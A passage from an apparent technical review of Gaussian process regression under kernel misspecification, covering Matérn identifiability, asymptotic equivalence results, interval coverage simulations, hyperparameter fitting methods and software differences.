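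The average covers only the kernels to which the analyst gave some probability. An analyst who averages over the lengthscale and amplitude of a squared exponential still assumes infinitely smooth functions. *Robust Prediction Variance Estimation for Gaussian Process Regression Under Covariance Smoothness Misspecification* (2026) shows that the uncertainty from estimating the hyperparameters shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while the effect of assuming the wrong smoothness does not. Correcting only for hyperparameter uncertainty therefore leaves out the smoothness error, however much data there are.

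An analyst can also average over different kernels, weighting each by its marginal likelihood times its prior probability. In the example, with the amplitude fixed at 1 and equal prior probabilities, the squared exponential gets a weight of 0.32 and the two Matérn kernels 0.34 each. The averaged standard deviation at the midpoint is 0.48, between the 0.17 of the smoothest kernel and the 0.68 of the roughest. That figure depends almost entirely on the equal prior probabilities. With prior probabilities of 90% on the squared exponential and 5% on each Matérn kernel, it would be about 0.25. The cosmologists' average over ν depends on their prior in the same way, because their chronometer data barely narrowed ν.

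### Searching larger families

Some methods let the data determine the form of the kernel. Compositional search starts from a few simple kernels, such as the squared exponential, periodic and linear. It tries adding and multiplying them, keeps the combination with the best score, and repeats. The score is usually the marginal likelihood with a penalty for each extra hyperparameter. The result is often easy to interpret, for instance as a trend plus a yearly cycle. The analyst still chooses the simple kernels, the rules for combining them and the penalty. Many other kernels may match the analyst's beliefs just as well, as in Stephenson and colleagues' carbon dioxide example.

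Spectral mixture kernels describe the spectral density as a sum of Gaussian bumps. With one input, the kernel is

$$k(r) = \sum_q w_q \exp\left(-\frac{v_q r^2}{2}\right)\cos(\mu_q r)$$

where each bump has a weight $w_q$, a centre $\mu_q$ and a variance $v_q$, all of which the computer fits. A single bump centred on zero is the squared exponential, and a narrow bump elsewhere lets the model continue an oscillation beyond the data. With enough bumps, such a kernel can come close to any stationary kernel. But any fixed number of bumps gives a density that falls faster than exponentially, so the kernel is analytic. For fixed hyperparameters, its variance therefore goes to zero everywhere as measurements fill any small region, by the result of Karvonen and Oates for analytic kernels. Flexible as it is, the family keeps the assumption that makes the squared exponential's error bars so small in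 gaps.

Deep kernel learning passes the inputs through a neural network g and applies a standard kernel to the outputs, giving k(g(x), g(x′)). The network's weights, often thousands or millions of them, become hyperparameters. Early papers suggested that the complexity term would prevent overfitting. Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021) tested this in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* on 200 points with a one-dimensional input. The deep kernel produced a jagged curve that went badly wrong outside the data. An ordinary squared exponential kernel fitted well, and even the same network without a Gaussian process overfitted less.

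They found the same pattern in larger problems. One task was to predict people's ages from 23,708 photographs of faces. When they doubled the number of photographs used in each training step from 100 to 200, a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood rose from 1.03 to 1.43. But the predictive distributions for new photographs got worse, with the average log density at the true ages falling from −4.7 to −10.4. The deep kernel still did much better than the plain network, whose average log density was −48.7 with 100 photographs per step.

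Ober and colleagues explain this through the fitted amplitude. At the best amplitude, the fit term equals −n/2, so kernels differ only in the complexity term. They argue that a flexible network improves this term by making all the data points highly correlated, including points that should not be.

Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, object that the fitted amplitude itself depends on the data and on the network. For noise-free data, the quantity to minimise is

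$$\frac{n}{2}\log\left(\frac{\mathbf{y}^{\top}K_1^{-1}\mathbf{y}}{n}\right) + \frac{1}{2}\log\det K_1$$

and its first part still measures the fit. The two-point example bears them out. For the values 0 and 1, the complexity of K₁ alone would be best with a correlation near 1, but the whole expression is best with a correlation of zero. The reply corrects the explanation and leaves the experimental results in place, however. Wilson and colleagues themselves accept that the marginal likelihood can be a poor guide to predictions on new data. They suggest other training objectives, and training the network separately first.

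Averaging over the network's weights worked better than maximising over them. On the 200 points, Ober and colleagues sampled the weights and other hyperparameters. This removed the overfitting and gave wider error bars outside the data than the squared exponential did. An approximate version raised the score on the photographs to 0.42. Averaging also requires a hyperprior over the weights, and few analysts have beliefs about individual weights.

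### Noise that absorbs the misfit

The fitted noise variance can hide a poor kernel. If the kernel cannot represent some of the function's variation, the fit may treat that variation as measurement error, as it did in Rasmussen and Williams's example when the lengthscale was too long.

Suppose a function is a slow trend plus a ripple of amplitude 0.5, the true noise standard deviation is 0.1, and the analyst's kernel has a lengthscale far longer than the ripple. The model treats the ripple, which has a variance of 0.125, as noise, so the fitted noise standard deviation is about √(0.01 + 0.125) = 0.37. The 95% intervals for new readings extend about 0.73 to either side and contain nearly all of them, so the model appears to work well. But if each prediction effectively averages 25 readings, the interval for the function itself extends only 0.14 to either side and contains the true value at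 about 19% of inputs. More readings narrow this interval further, but it remains centred on a curve that omits the ripple.

Grozavescu and Girolami (2026), in *When Noise Estimation Hides Basis Misspecification in Repeated Bayesian Inverse Problems*, analysed this effect in models that reconstruct a field, such as the inside of an object in a scanner, from indirect measurements. Their models can represent only combinations of a fixed set of patterns. They proved that when the prior variance of those patterns is large compared with the noise, the fitted noise variance absorbs whatever the patterns cannot represent. In simulations, the share of intervals containing the true field fell from 85% to 33% as the unrepresented part grew, while the share containing the observations changed by only two percentage points. Fixing the noise at its true value revealed the problem but did not correct the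 intervals for the field.

An ordinary kernel with a fitted lengthscale is less restricted, because a shorter lengthscale lets the model follow the ripple. Whether the fitted lengthscale is short enough depends on the amount of data and on what other variation the kernel has to fit. With few or widely spaced readings, a short lengthscale with little noise and a long one with a lot of noise can have similar marginal likelihoods. Separate information about the noise, such as the instrument's known accuracy or repeated readings at the same input, can show which fit is right. The function has the same value in every repeat, so repeated readings differ only because of noise.

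## When does more data make the choice of kernel stop mattering?

More measurements can make the choice of kernel matter less, even if they don't determine which kernel is right. Whether this happens depends on where the new measurements lie and on what is wrong with the kernel.

*Asymptotically Equivalent Prediction in Multivariate Geostatistics* (2020) distinguishes two ways for data to accumulate. Under infill asymptotics, the region stays fixed and the measurements in it become denser. Under increasing-domain asymptotics, the region grows with the number of measurements, and neighbouring measurements stay at least some minimum distance apart. A mining company that drills between its existing boreholes is infilling, while one that extends its grid into the next valley is increasing the domain.

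### Could endless data tell two kernels apart?

Suppose an analyst takes n + 1 evenly spaced, noise-free readings between x = 0 and x = 1 of a function drawn from a Gaussian process whose Matérn kernel has ν = 1/2, variance A and length scale ℓ. The squared difference between neighbouring readings averages 2A(1 − exp(−1/(nℓ))), which is close to 2A/(nℓ) when n is large. The n squared differences therefore add up to about 2A/ℓ, and the random variation in this total shrinks to zero as n grows, so infinitely many readings would determine the ratio A/ℓ exactly.

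Two kernels with different ratios are therefore distinguishable in principle. The probability distributions (measures) that they assign to functions on the interval are orthogonal, meaning that some event, here "the total tends to 2", has probability one under one kernel and zero under the other. Two measures are equivalent if they agree on which events have probability one, and then no test could identify the right kernel with certainty, however many readings the analyst took. Stein and Handcock (1989), in *Some Asymptotic Properties of Kriging When the Covariance Function Is Misspecified*, note that any two Gaussian measures are either orthogonal or equivalent.

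Amplitude 1 with lengthscale 1 and amplitude 2 with lengthscale 2 have the same ratio of amplitude to lengthscale, and for ν = 1/2 their measures are equivalent on any bounded interval. If the function comes from the first kernel, the average log likelihood ratio in its favour on an interval of length T has a ceiling of ½(log 2 − ½) + T/16, even with unlimited noise-free readings.

| Length of the interval | Ceiling on the average log likelihood ratio | Corresponding likelihood ratio |
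|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 6.3 | 570 |

Adding readings within an interval of length 1 could never give more than weak evidence about which kernel is correct, while extending the interval eventually settles the question. By contrast, a kernel with amplitude 1 and lengthscale 2 has half the true ratio. Each closely spaced reading adds about 0.15 to the average log likelihood ratio against it, so 100 readings are usually millions of times less likely under this kernel than under the true one.

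### The ratio that infill data determine

Zhang (2004), in *Inconsistent Estimation and Asymptotically Equal Interpolations in Model-Based Geostatistics*, proved the general result for Matérn kernels of the same known smoothness with one, two or three inputs. Two such kernels are equivalent on a bounded region if and only if they have the same value of

$$\frac{A}{\ell^{2\nu}}$$

Therefore, no method can reliably converge on the true amplitude or the true lengthscale by infilling. A method that converged on the true lengthscale under one kernel would converge on the same value under every equivalent kernel, even though their lengthscales differ. But Zhang also proved that if the analyst fixes the lengthscale at any value, even a wrong one, and fits the amplitude by maximum likelihood, the resulting ratio converges to the true one.

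He found the same pattern in simulations with modest amounts of data. He drew 1,000 functions on a unit square from a kernel with ν = 1/2, amplitude 1 and lengthscale 0.2, which gives a true ratio of 5. Increasing the number of readings from 125 to 289 reduced the standard deviation of the fitted lengthscale only from 0.066 to 0.058, while that of the fitted ratio fell from 0.78 to 0.46. For pairs of amplitude and lengthscale with the same ratio, the likelihood was almost flat towards longer lengthscales. He suggests that this explains the long, flat ridges that other statisticians had found when fitting kernels to spatial data.

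Whether data can distinguish two Matérn kernels with the same ratio depends on the number of inputs. At high frequencies, their spectral densities differ by a fraction proportional to 1/ω². The evidence for telling them apart comes from summing the squares of these fractions over all frequencies. With d inputs, the number of frequencies of size about ω grows as ω^(d−1), so the total behaves like the sum of ω^(d−5), which is finite for up to three inputs and infinite for four or more. Ethan Anderes proved that the amplitude and lengthscale are separately identifiable with five or more inputs. Pillai (2026), in *Microergodicity implies orthogonality of Matérn fields on bounded domains in $\mathbb{R}^4$*, proved the same for four, where the evidence grows only with the logarithm of the highest frequency. Doubling that logarithm by raising the highest frequency from 10 to 100 would take about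 10,000 times as many points on a four-dimensional grid, so identifiability with four inputs is mostly theoretical.

Measurement noise slows learning but doesn't change what can be learned from the data. According to *On identifiability and consistency of the nugget in Gaussian spatial process models* (2019), infilling with up to three input dimensions can determine only the ratio and the noise variance. *The Role of the Range Parameter for Estimation and Prediction in Geostatistics* (Kaufman and Shaby, 2011) cites a simplified case with noise in which the error in the estimated ratio shrinks as n^(−1/4) instead of n^(−1/2), so halving the error takes 16 times as many readings instead of four.

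Averaging over hyperparameters doesn't solve the problem either. *Bayesian Fixed-domain Asymptotics for Covariance Parameters in a Gaussian Process Model* (2020) points out that, since no estimator converges on the true amplitude and lengthscale, a posterior distribution cannot be expected to converge on them. The hyperprior therefore continues to influence the posterior for both, however dense the data become. Bachoc adds that few such results exist for kernels outside the Matérn family.

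### When a wrong kernel predicts as well as the right one

Inside the measured region, an analyst may not need to know the amplitude and lengthscale separately. For ν = 1/2 and no noise, the posterior variance midway across a gap of width g depends only on the two readings at its ends, and beyond the last reading it depends only on that reading:

$$v_{\text{gap}} = A\tanh\left(\frac{g}{2\ell}\right), \qquad v_{\text{beyond}} = A\left(1-e^{-2h/\ell}\right)$$

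Here h is the distance from the last reading.

| Amplitude and lengthscale | Ratio | Midway across a gap of 0.1 | Midway across a gap of 1 | 0.1 beyond the last reading | 2 beyond the last reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 0.04996 | 0.462 | 0.181 | 0.98 |
| 2 and 2 | 1 | 0.04999 | 0.490 | 0.190 | 1.73 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.02499 | 0.245 | 0.095 | 0.86 |

In a gap of 0.1, the two kernels with the same ratio give variances that differ by less than 0.1%. The kernel with half the ratio gives half the variance, and narrowing the gap further would not correct this.

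Michael Stein proved general versions of these patterns. Stein (1988), in *Asymptotically Efficient Prediction of a Random Field with a Misspecified Covariance Function*, showed that if the wrong kernel is equivalent to the right one, the mean squared error of its prediction at an input, divided by the smallest achievable error, tends to one as measurements accumulate around that input. Stein (1990), in *Uniform Asymptotic Optimality of Linear Predictions of a Random Field*, showed that this holds for all predictions in the region at once as the measurements become dense. Stein and Handcock add that the variance calculated from the wrong kernel, divided by the true mean squared error, also tends to one.

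Good predictions don't require equivalence. Multiplying a kernel by a constant makes its measure orthogonal to the original but doesn't change predictions from noise-free data. If the wrong kernel is equivalent to a constant multiple of the right one, its predictions are still optimal in the limit, but its variances stay wrong by that constant factor. The kernel with amplitude 1 and lengthscale 2 is an example.

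In 1993 Stein replaced equivalence with a simpler condition on the spectral densities. Kaufman and Shaby apply it to Matérn kernels with the right ν and up to three inputs:

- For predictions as good as the best in the limit, any lengthscale will do.
- For correct variances, the ratio A/ℓ^(2ν) must also be right.

Without noise, the ratio affects only the error bars, so they warn against the common misreading that predictions improve because the estimated ratio converges. They prove that the variances become correct in the limit if the lengthscale is fixed at any value and only the amplitude is fitted. When both are fitted, as is usual, they prove that the ratio converges just as fast as if the lengthscale were known, but they only conjecture that the variances become correct. Stein's theorems assume that the wrong kernel stays fixed as data accumulate, whereas a fitted kernel changes with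 every new reading.

Kirchner and Bolin (2020), in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for asymptotically optimal linear prediction of random fields*, give the exact conditions under which every prediction in the region is as good as the best in the limit. The two kernels must have the same RKHS with comparable norms, and the ratio of the variances they assign must approach a constant for finer and finer patterns. The difference between the two prior means must also belong to the RKHS. These conditions are weaker than equivalence and don't require the squared deviations from the constant ratio to have a finite sum. Matérn kernels with the same ν can therefore predict equally well in the limit even with four or more input dimensions, where they could be distinguished with unlimited data.

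A kernel that is right at very small distances can still give wrong error bars, even when the data are dense. Stein and Handcock show this with the triangular kernel, which falls in a straight line from its maximum to zero. They predict the function at x = 0 from readings a small distance δ apart, from x = δ to just past x = 1. A kernel that reaches zero at a distance of 1 gives the readings at x = 1 and x = 1 + δ weights of −½ and ½, because it has a corner at that distance. It assigns this prediction a variance of 1.5δ. If the true kernel has the same slope near zero but reaches zero at a distance of 2, the true error variance is 2.5δ. The first kernel's standard deviation is therefore too small by a factor of 1.3, however small δ is.

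These results also hold for functions that don't come from a Gaussian process, as long as the kernel describes their covariances. Stein and Handcock caution that the variance is then an average over all possible sets of readings, and may be misleading for the set that the analyst has.

### Why the mean is more forgiving than the variance

The kernel affects the posterior mean only through the weights that it gives the readings. *Robust Prediction Variance Estimation for Gaussian Process Regression Under Covariance Smoothness Misspecification* gives the extra squared error from using weights **w** when the best weights are **w**\*:

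$$(\mathbf{w}-\mathbf{w}^*)^{\top}(K+\sigma^2 I)(\mathbf{w}-\mathbf{w}^*)$$

K is the matrix for the true kernel. The expression is quadratic in the error in the weights, so a small error has a much smaller effect on the prediction error. For a gap of width 1, the true kernel with amplitude 1 and lengthscale 1 gives each neighbouring reading a weight of 0.443. A kernel with lengthscale 2 gives each a weight of 0.485, which is 9% too large, but the squared error rises by only 1%. The error in the posterior variance is not quadratic in this way, and if the second kernel's amplitude is also 1, its posterior variance is 47% too small.

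### The wrong smoothness

If ν is wrong, the ratio of the true kernel's spectral density to the model's goes to zero or infinity at high frequencies, and no choice of amplitude or lengthscale can satisfy the conditions for optimal prediction. In principle, an analyst with unlimited data could detect the mistake, because kernels with different ν are always orthogonal. But with noisy data the likelihood can be nearly flat in ν, and many analysts choose ν in advance instead of estimating it.

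The effect of the kernel choice can be calculated for evenly spaced, noise-free readings of a function with one input. As the readings become dense, predictions from a kernel with ν = 1/2 approach straight lines between neighbouring readings, and predictions from a kernel with ν = 3/2 approach a smooth curve, the cubic spline. The table gives the limits for a prediction midway between two readings, with the model's lengthscale fixed and its amplitude fitted by maximum likelihood.

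| True ν | Model's ν | Increase in squared error over the best prediction | True error variance divided by the model's variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | none | 1 |
| 1/2 | 3/2 | 9% | 5.7 |
| 3/2 | 1/2 | 91% | falls to zero |

When the model is too smooth, the predictions are only slightly worse than the best ones, but the error bars are too narrow by a factor of 2.4 (the square root of 5.7). More data do not remove this factor, which is an example of the constant that Karvonen's result on the fitted amplitude leaves unknown. Fixing the amplitude makes the error bars far worse. If both kernels have amplitude 1 and lengthscale 1, the model becomes more overconfident with more data, and the typical error grows from about 15 posterior standard deviations at a spacing of 0.1 to about 155 at a spacing of 0.01.

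When the model is too rough, its error bars are too wide, and increasingly so as the readings become denser. Its straight-line predictions also don't take advantage of the function's smoothness, so the squared error is almost twice what it could be. In these examples, the predictions still converge to the true function at the best possible rate with either kind of mistake, which is useful for someone who needs only the predictions.

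The smoother model performs well only if the readings are evenly spaced. Suppose they come in pairs, with gaps between pairs 100 times as wide as the distance within them. A model with ν = 3/2 estimates the function's slope from each pair and extends that slope into the gap. If the true function has ν = 1/2, it has no well-defined slope, and the estimate is mostly random variation. The squared error in the middle of the gap is then about 13 times that of a straight line between the nearest readings.

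As mentioned earlier, the effect of the wrong smoothness persists with noisy data too.

### How dense is dense enough?

Even with the right smoothness, the theory may describe a given data set poorly. Kaufman and Shaby simulated functions on a unit square with 400, 900 and 1,600 readings and compared predictions using the true lengthscale with those using a wrong one. The table shows the increase in mean squared error when the lengthscale was one-fifth of the true value.

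| ν | Distance at which the true correlation falls to 0.05 | 400 readings | 900 readings | 1,600 readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 6.5% | 2.3% | 0.9% |
| 1/2 | 0.1 | 37% | 56% | 66% |
| 3/2 | 1 | 166% | 84% | 42% |
| 3/2 | 0.1 | 103% | 218% | 351% |

When the correlation extends across the square, using the wrong lengthscale matters less as readings are added, as the theory predicts. When the correlation falls to 0.05 within a distance of 0.1, using the wrong lengthscale matters more as readings are added, at least up to 1,600. In this second case, the model with the wrong lengthscale assumes that the correlation disappears within about 0.02, which is less than the typical spacing of 1,600 readings (0.025). It therefore treats neighbouring readings as nearly unrelated and cannot use information that a model with the true kernel can. The theory would apply only once the readings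 were much closer together than the model's lengthscale.

A lengthscale that was too long did less harm. Doubling it raised the error by at most 12% with 400 readings and 3.4% with 1,600. Fitting the lengthscale by maximum likelihood raised the error by at most 0.2% in every case, so Kaufman and Shaby recommend fitting it rather than relying on the theorem that any value will do.

Zhang reached similar conclusions about the ratio with only 289 readings. When the true kernel had amplitude 1 and lengthscale 0.2, amplitude 2 with lengthscale 0.4 gave almost the same predictions and variances. Amplitude 1.8 with lengthscale 0.4 gave similar predictions but noticeably different variances, even though its covariance curve looked closer to the true one.

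Extending the region, by contrast, can reveal both the amplitude and the lengthscale, but it does not shrink the gaps between readings. The kernel's assumptions about the function within those gaps, including its smoothness, therefore keep their full effect. The kernel multiplied by cos(2πr) in the previous section is an extreme example.

### Beyond the data

In the example with ν = 1/2, the two kernels with the same ratio agree closely in small gaps but not far outside the data. Two units beyond the last reading, their variances are 0.98 and 1.73, so their 95% intervals extend 1.94 and 2.58 to either side of the prediction. If the last reading is 1 and the prior mean is 0, the predictions are 0.14 and 0.37. Unlimited readings inside the region would not bring these numbers closer, because both predictions depend only on the last reading. Nor could unlimited readings show which kernel was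 right. Zhang points out that cross-validation cannot effectively detect a wrong kernel that is equivalent to the true one, and such a kernel can still be badly wrong outside the region.

At a small distance h outside the region, the variance is approximately 2hA/ℓ. This depends on the kernel's parameters only through the ratio A/ℓ, so it is the same for both kernels. As h grows, the variance approaches the amplitude and the prediction approaches the prior mean. Infilling cannot determine the amplitude, so far from the data both the variance and the prediction depend on the analyst's assumptions.

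The squared exponential kernel appears to escape this limit. Stein and Handcock note that it is not equivalent to any other kernel, or to itself with a different lengthscale. In theory, infinitely many noise-free readings from a short interval would therefore reveal its amplitude and lengthscale, and with them the entire function, but this again relies on the function being analytic.

Extending the region lets the analyst estimate the lengthscale and amplitude, and so choose between the intervals of ±1.94 and ±2.58. The analyst still has to assume that the function will keep varying beyond the last reading as it did before. If the mining company's grid stops at a geological fault, boreholes on one side can't show whether the same kernel describes the rock on the other, however many the company drills.

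## How often do 95% intervals miss when the kernel is wrong?

A simulation can show how often the error bars fail with 50 or 100 readings, because the experimenter draws the true function and can check whether each interval contains it. Theorems about ever denser readings do not give that rate. Roberto Rivera ran such a simulation for *Robust Prediction Variance Estimation for Gaussian Process Regression Under Covariance Smoothness Misspecification* (2026), always fitting a squared exponential kernel, even to functions much rougher than that kernel allows.

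### One model and four kinds of function

Rivera drew functions on the unit square from a Gaussian process with mean zero, amplitude 5.5 and lengthscale 0.3, and measured them with a noise variance of 0.55. The true kernel was either the squared exponential or a Matérn kernel with ν = 5/2, 3/2 or 1/2. For every data set, Rivera fitted the model's lengthscale, amplitude and noise variance, then calculated 95% intervals for the function's value at three inputs that had no readings. Rivera ran 1,000 repetitions for each combination of kernel and sample size. The table gives the coverage at the input (0.51, 0.51), near the centre, when the readings were on a regular grid.

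| True kernel | 36 readings | 49 readings | 100 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential (model is right) | 91% | 92% | 94% |
| Matérn, ν = 5/2 | 84% | 84% | 88% |
| Matérn, ν = 3/2 | 76% | 79% | 82% |
| Matérn, ν = 1/2 | 62% | 69% | 63% |

With 100 readings, the intervals missed 6% of the time when the kernel was right and 37% of the time when the function was roughest. Chance could move any of these figures by only two or three percentage points. At the other two inputs, which are nearer the edge of the square, the intervals missed a little less often for the roughest functions, 31% of the time. The error bars are wider there, which makes up for part of the error in the kernel.

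With 100 readings, the average interval at the centre widened from 0.98 for the smoothest functions to 2.11 for the roughest. But for the roughest functions, the true mean squared error was about 4.3 times the model's variance, so the intervals needed to be about twice as wide as they were. A normally distributed error with a standard deviation 2.1 times the model's falls inside the model's 95% interval about 65% of the time, close to the 63% in the simulation. The intervals were too narrow partly because the fit treats fine variation in the function as measurement noise, as in the earlier example of the trend and the ripple.

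### Why more readings did not help

Coverage for the roughest functions was highest with 49 readings (69%) because of the layout of the grid. A 7 × 7 grid has a reading at (0.5, 0.5), very close to the input, while in the other two grids the input lies near the middle of a cell. Between those two grids, coverage for the roughest functions hardly changed (62% and 63%), and for the milder mistakes it rose by four to six points.

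Rivera repeated the simulation with a Latin hypercube design, which divides each axis into as many slices as there are readings and puts one reading in each slice. With this design, increasing the number of readings from 36 to 100 did not improve coverage at the centre for any of the three Matérn kernels. For ν = 3/2, coverage was 80% with 36 readings and 77% with 100.

Rivera explains this with a theorem about the extra squared error caused by the wrong weights. Under the theorem, the extra error settles at a positive constant if no setting of the model's hyperparameters gives a measure equivalent to the true one, as when a squared exponential model is fitted to a Matérn function.

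The proof assumes that measurement noise keeps even the best prediction's error above some positive level, no matter how dense the readings are. This is doubtful, since averaging more and more readings close to an input removes the noise, so the simulations are better evidence than the theorem. Coverage depends on the ratio of the true squared error to the model's variance, and this ratio can stay well above one while both shrink. In the earlier noise-free example, with a model of smoothness 3/2 and a function of smoothness 1/2, the ratio settled at 5.7. Rivera's simulations stop at 100 readings, so they do not show what happens with thousands.

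### Corrections for estimated hyperparameters

Besides averaging over the hyperparameters, analysts can account for uncertainty in them with the parametric bootstrap, which Wang and Wall proposed for this purpose in 2003. This method simulates many data sets from the fitted model (300 in Rivera's study) and refits the hyperparameters to each. It then measures how much the prediction from the original data varies across refits and adds this variation to the predictive variance. A second version doubles the added amount.

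The bootstrap cannot detect a wrong kernel because it simulates every data set from the fitted squared exponential model, so none is as rough as the real data. The correction also shrinks as the number of readings grows. For the roughest functions on the grid, doubling the correction raised coverage at the centre from 62% to 76% with 36 readings, but only from 63% to 69% with 100.

### Learning the correction from prediction errors

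Rivera's own correction compares the model's variances with the errors that it makes on readings it has not seen:

1. The computer splits the readings at random into five groups, refits the model to four of them and predicts the fifth, until every group has had its turn. It does this for 20 random splits.
2. For each reading, it averages the squared prediction errors and subtracts an estimate of the noise variance. This estimate comes from how much readings at the shortest distances differ, not from the fitted model, whose noise variance may include misfit.
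3. It divides the result by the average variance that the model predicted for that reading. A ratio of 1 means that the variance was right, and a ratio of 4 means that the error bar was half as wide as it should have been. Single squared errors vary a lot, so ratios below 0.5 or above 4 are set to those limits.
4. For a new input, it takes a weighted geometric mean of the ratios, with more weight on nearby readings, and multiplies the model's variance by it. The geometric mean of 2 and ½ is 1, so equal mistakes in opposite directions cancel.
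5. If the prediction errors have more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce, it replaces 1.96 with a larger number from a Student's t distribution.

The table compares the methods at the centre of the grid with 100 readings. The numbers in brackets are average interval widths.

| True kernel | Uncorrected | Bootstrap, doubled | Rivera's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential | 94% (0.98) | 96% (1.08) | 99% (1.67) |
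| Matérn, ν = 5/2 | 88% (1.27) | 89% (1.39) | 96% (1.88) |
| Matérn, ν = 3/2 | 82% (1.48) | 85% (1.61) | 94% (2.14) |
| Matérn, ν = 1/2 | 63% (2.11) | 69% (2.43) | 86% (3.65) |

The correction brings coverage closest to 95% for the two intermediate kernels. When the model is right, it makes the intervals 70% wider than necessary. This excess grows with the amount of data, and was 33% with 36 readings. Rivera attributes the excess to cross-validation, which trains each model on only four-fifths of the readings and so overstates the full model's error.

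For the roughest functions, the corrected intervals still miss 14% of the time on the grid and 19% with the Latin hypercube design. One reason is that the cap keeps every ratio below 4, so their average cannot reach the 4.3 that the variance needed, although the Student's t adjustment adds some width. Another reason, according to Rivera, is that the effect of the wrong kernel appears weaker in the errors at the measured inputs.

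Rivera argues that the correction is still worth using, because an assumed kernel is almost never exactly right and intervals that are too narrow do more harm than intervals that are too wide. This is reasonable for someone committed to the squared exponential, but the study includes no cases where the model is rougher than the function. It also does not try the obvious alternative of fitting the smoothness ν along with the other hyperparameters, or conformal methods, which build intervals without estimating a variance.

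### Likelihood or cross-validation?

Fitting by cross-validation instead of the marginal likelihood can help when the kernel is wrong. Bachoc (2013), in *Cross Validation and Maximum Likelihood estimations of hyper-parameters of Gaussian processes*, tested when it does. The main simulations used functions of five inputs, with 70 noise-free readings. The model's smoothness or lengthscale was fixed at a wrong value, and only the amplitude was fitted. Bachoc measured how far the model's variances were from the true expected squared errors.

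When the kernel was right, the marginal likelihood gave a better estimate of the amplitude than cross-validation did. Both estimates are right on average, but the marginal likelihood estimate varies as little as any unbiased estimate can, with a standard deviation of 14% of the true value for 100 readings, and the cross-validation estimate varies more. When the kernel was wrong enough, cross-validation gave more accurate variances, provided that the readings were placed at random or in a Latin hypercube design.

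On a regular grid, the ranking of the two methods reversed, because leaving out one grid point only tests how well the model predicts at grid points. The amplitude that suits those predictions may be quite wrong between the points, and it was when the kernel had the wrong smoothness. When Bachoc increased the number of readings, the bias in the variance levelled off at a positive value under both methods, though the value was lower for cross-validation. This agrees with Rivera's finding for noisy data.

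Bachoc then fitted the lengthscales too, using 100 readings of two smooth test functions, one with three inputs and the other with ten. With the Matérn kernel of ν = 1/2, which is far too rough for these functions, cross-validation gave slightly better error bars than the marginal likelihood for both. For the three-input function, the squared errors and the predicted variances typically differed by a factor of about 1.3 with cross-validation and 1.4 with the marginal likelihood. Cross-validation did much worse than the marginal likelihood when the kernel suited the function. For the ten-input function, using the squared exponential kernel with a separate lengthscale for each input, the factors were 4.8 with cross-validation and 2.2 with the marginal likelihood.

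### Smoothness matters more than the fitting method

Petit, Bect and colleagues (2021), in *Parameter selection in Gaussian process interpolation*, ran a much larger comparison. They fitted Matérn kernels to 16 noise-free test problems at three sample sizes, with seven ways of choosing the hyperparameters. One problem was the response of an electronic filter whose shape depends on six measurements. For this problem, they fitted models to 100 random sets of 60 simulations and tested each model on the other 9,940.

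The table gives coverage for two of the fitting methods. Cross-validation is leave-one-out, scored by squared error. The last column gives the mean squared error of predictions from the marginal likelihood fit, relative to the error at ν = 5/2.

| Model's ν | Coverage, marginal likelihood | Coverage, cross-validation | Relative squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 99.3% | 92.3% | 1,540 |
| 3/2 | 99.2% | 91.2% | 4.5 |
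| 5/2 | 96.5% | 88.3% | 1 |
| 7/2 | 92.7% | 84.2% | 1.2 |
| Infinite (squared exponential) | 76.3% | 74.5% | 2.9 |
| Fitted to the data | 96.3% | 82.4% | 1.0 |

The squared exponential's intervals missed almost a quarter of the time, although the filter's response is very smooth and the kernel's predictions were fairly good. The roughest kernel, ν = 1/2, almost never missed, but only because its intervals were extremely wide. Petit and colleagues calculated a score that adds each interval's width to a penalty for missing, and ν = 1/2 scored 55 times worse than ν = 5/2.

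Changing ν altered the errors far more than changing the fitting method did. On the filter problem, the methods' errors usually differed by at most a factor of two, except for one method that performed badly everywhere. Across the benchmark, wherever the errors varied a lot, ν typically accounted for more than 80% of the variation. Petit and colleagues therefore recommend fitting ν by marginal likelihood along with the other hyperparameters. When a default is needed, they suggest 5/2 or 7/2, because a kernel that is too rough reduces accuracy much more than one that is slightly too smooth. They warn that choosing ν too large is still likely to make the intervals too narrow.

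Petit and colleagues found the marginal likelihood more robust than cross-validation when the kernel was too smooth. This seems to contradict Bachoc, but the two studies barely overlap on such kernels, because Bachoc's results for them come from simulations that fitted only the amplitude. When Bachoc fitted the lengthscales, the only clearly wrong kernel was too rough, and Petit and colleagues also found that cross-validation helps a little in that case.

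Petit and colleagues based their advice to fit ν on noise-free data, with at least ten readings for every input variable. Noisy readings like Rivera's may barely determine ν.

### The same kernel in different software

Two analysts who choose the same kernel can get different error bars if they use different software. Erickson, Ankenman and Sanchez (2017, *Comparison of Gaussian process modeling software*) compared eight packages after noticing that two of them disagreed, especially about the size of the prediction error. They gave every package the same model, a squared exponential kernel with a constant mean, and left most other settings at their defaults, as a typical user would.

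In their simplest example, three R packages fitted the same six points. The curve from laGP passed smoothly through all of them. The curve from mlegp also passed through the points but fell back to the mean between them, as happens when the lengthscale is very short. The curve from DiceKriging was so smooth that it missed the points by a wide margin, which is possible only if the model includes noise or a nugget.

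All the packages use essentially the same formulas, so Erickson and colleagues attribute the differences to the fitted hyperparameters. Each package searches for the highest likelihood in its own way. Where the likelihood has long flat ridges, like those in Zhang's simulations, two searches can easily stop in different places. The packages also treat the nugget differently. GPfit, for example, doesn't estimate it but uses the smallest value that keeps the arithmetic stable.

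Defaults can even change the kernel. GPfit uses an exponent of 1.95 instead of the squared exponential's 2, and Erickson and colleagues had to reset it for most of their tests. With any exponent below 2, the model's sample functions have no derivative. The effect is slight at ordinary distances, because the typical slope between two points grows by only about 6% each time the distance between them shrinks tenfold.

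Erickson and colleagues wanted error bars that an engineer could use to decide where to run a simulation next and when to stop. If two packages give different error bars for the same data and kernel, an engineer using one may stop while an engineer using the other keeps going.

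## Can any method give intervals that are both narrow and always reliable?

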